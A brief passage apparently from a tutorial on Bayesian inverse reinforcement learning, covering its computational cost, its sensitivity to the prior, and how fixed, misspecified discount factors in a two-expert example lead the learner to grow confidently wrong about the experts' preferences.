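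Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation in large environments, because the learner generally has to solve a planning problem to compute the likelihood of each candidate reward. Its probabilities also depend on the prior, especially where the demonstrations can't distinguish the candidates. Model error can still mislead the learner. If the prior allows any $d$ and $D$ in the two-expert example but fixes the discount factors at 0.6 and 0.9, more data will make the learner increasingly certain that both experts dislike the green button.
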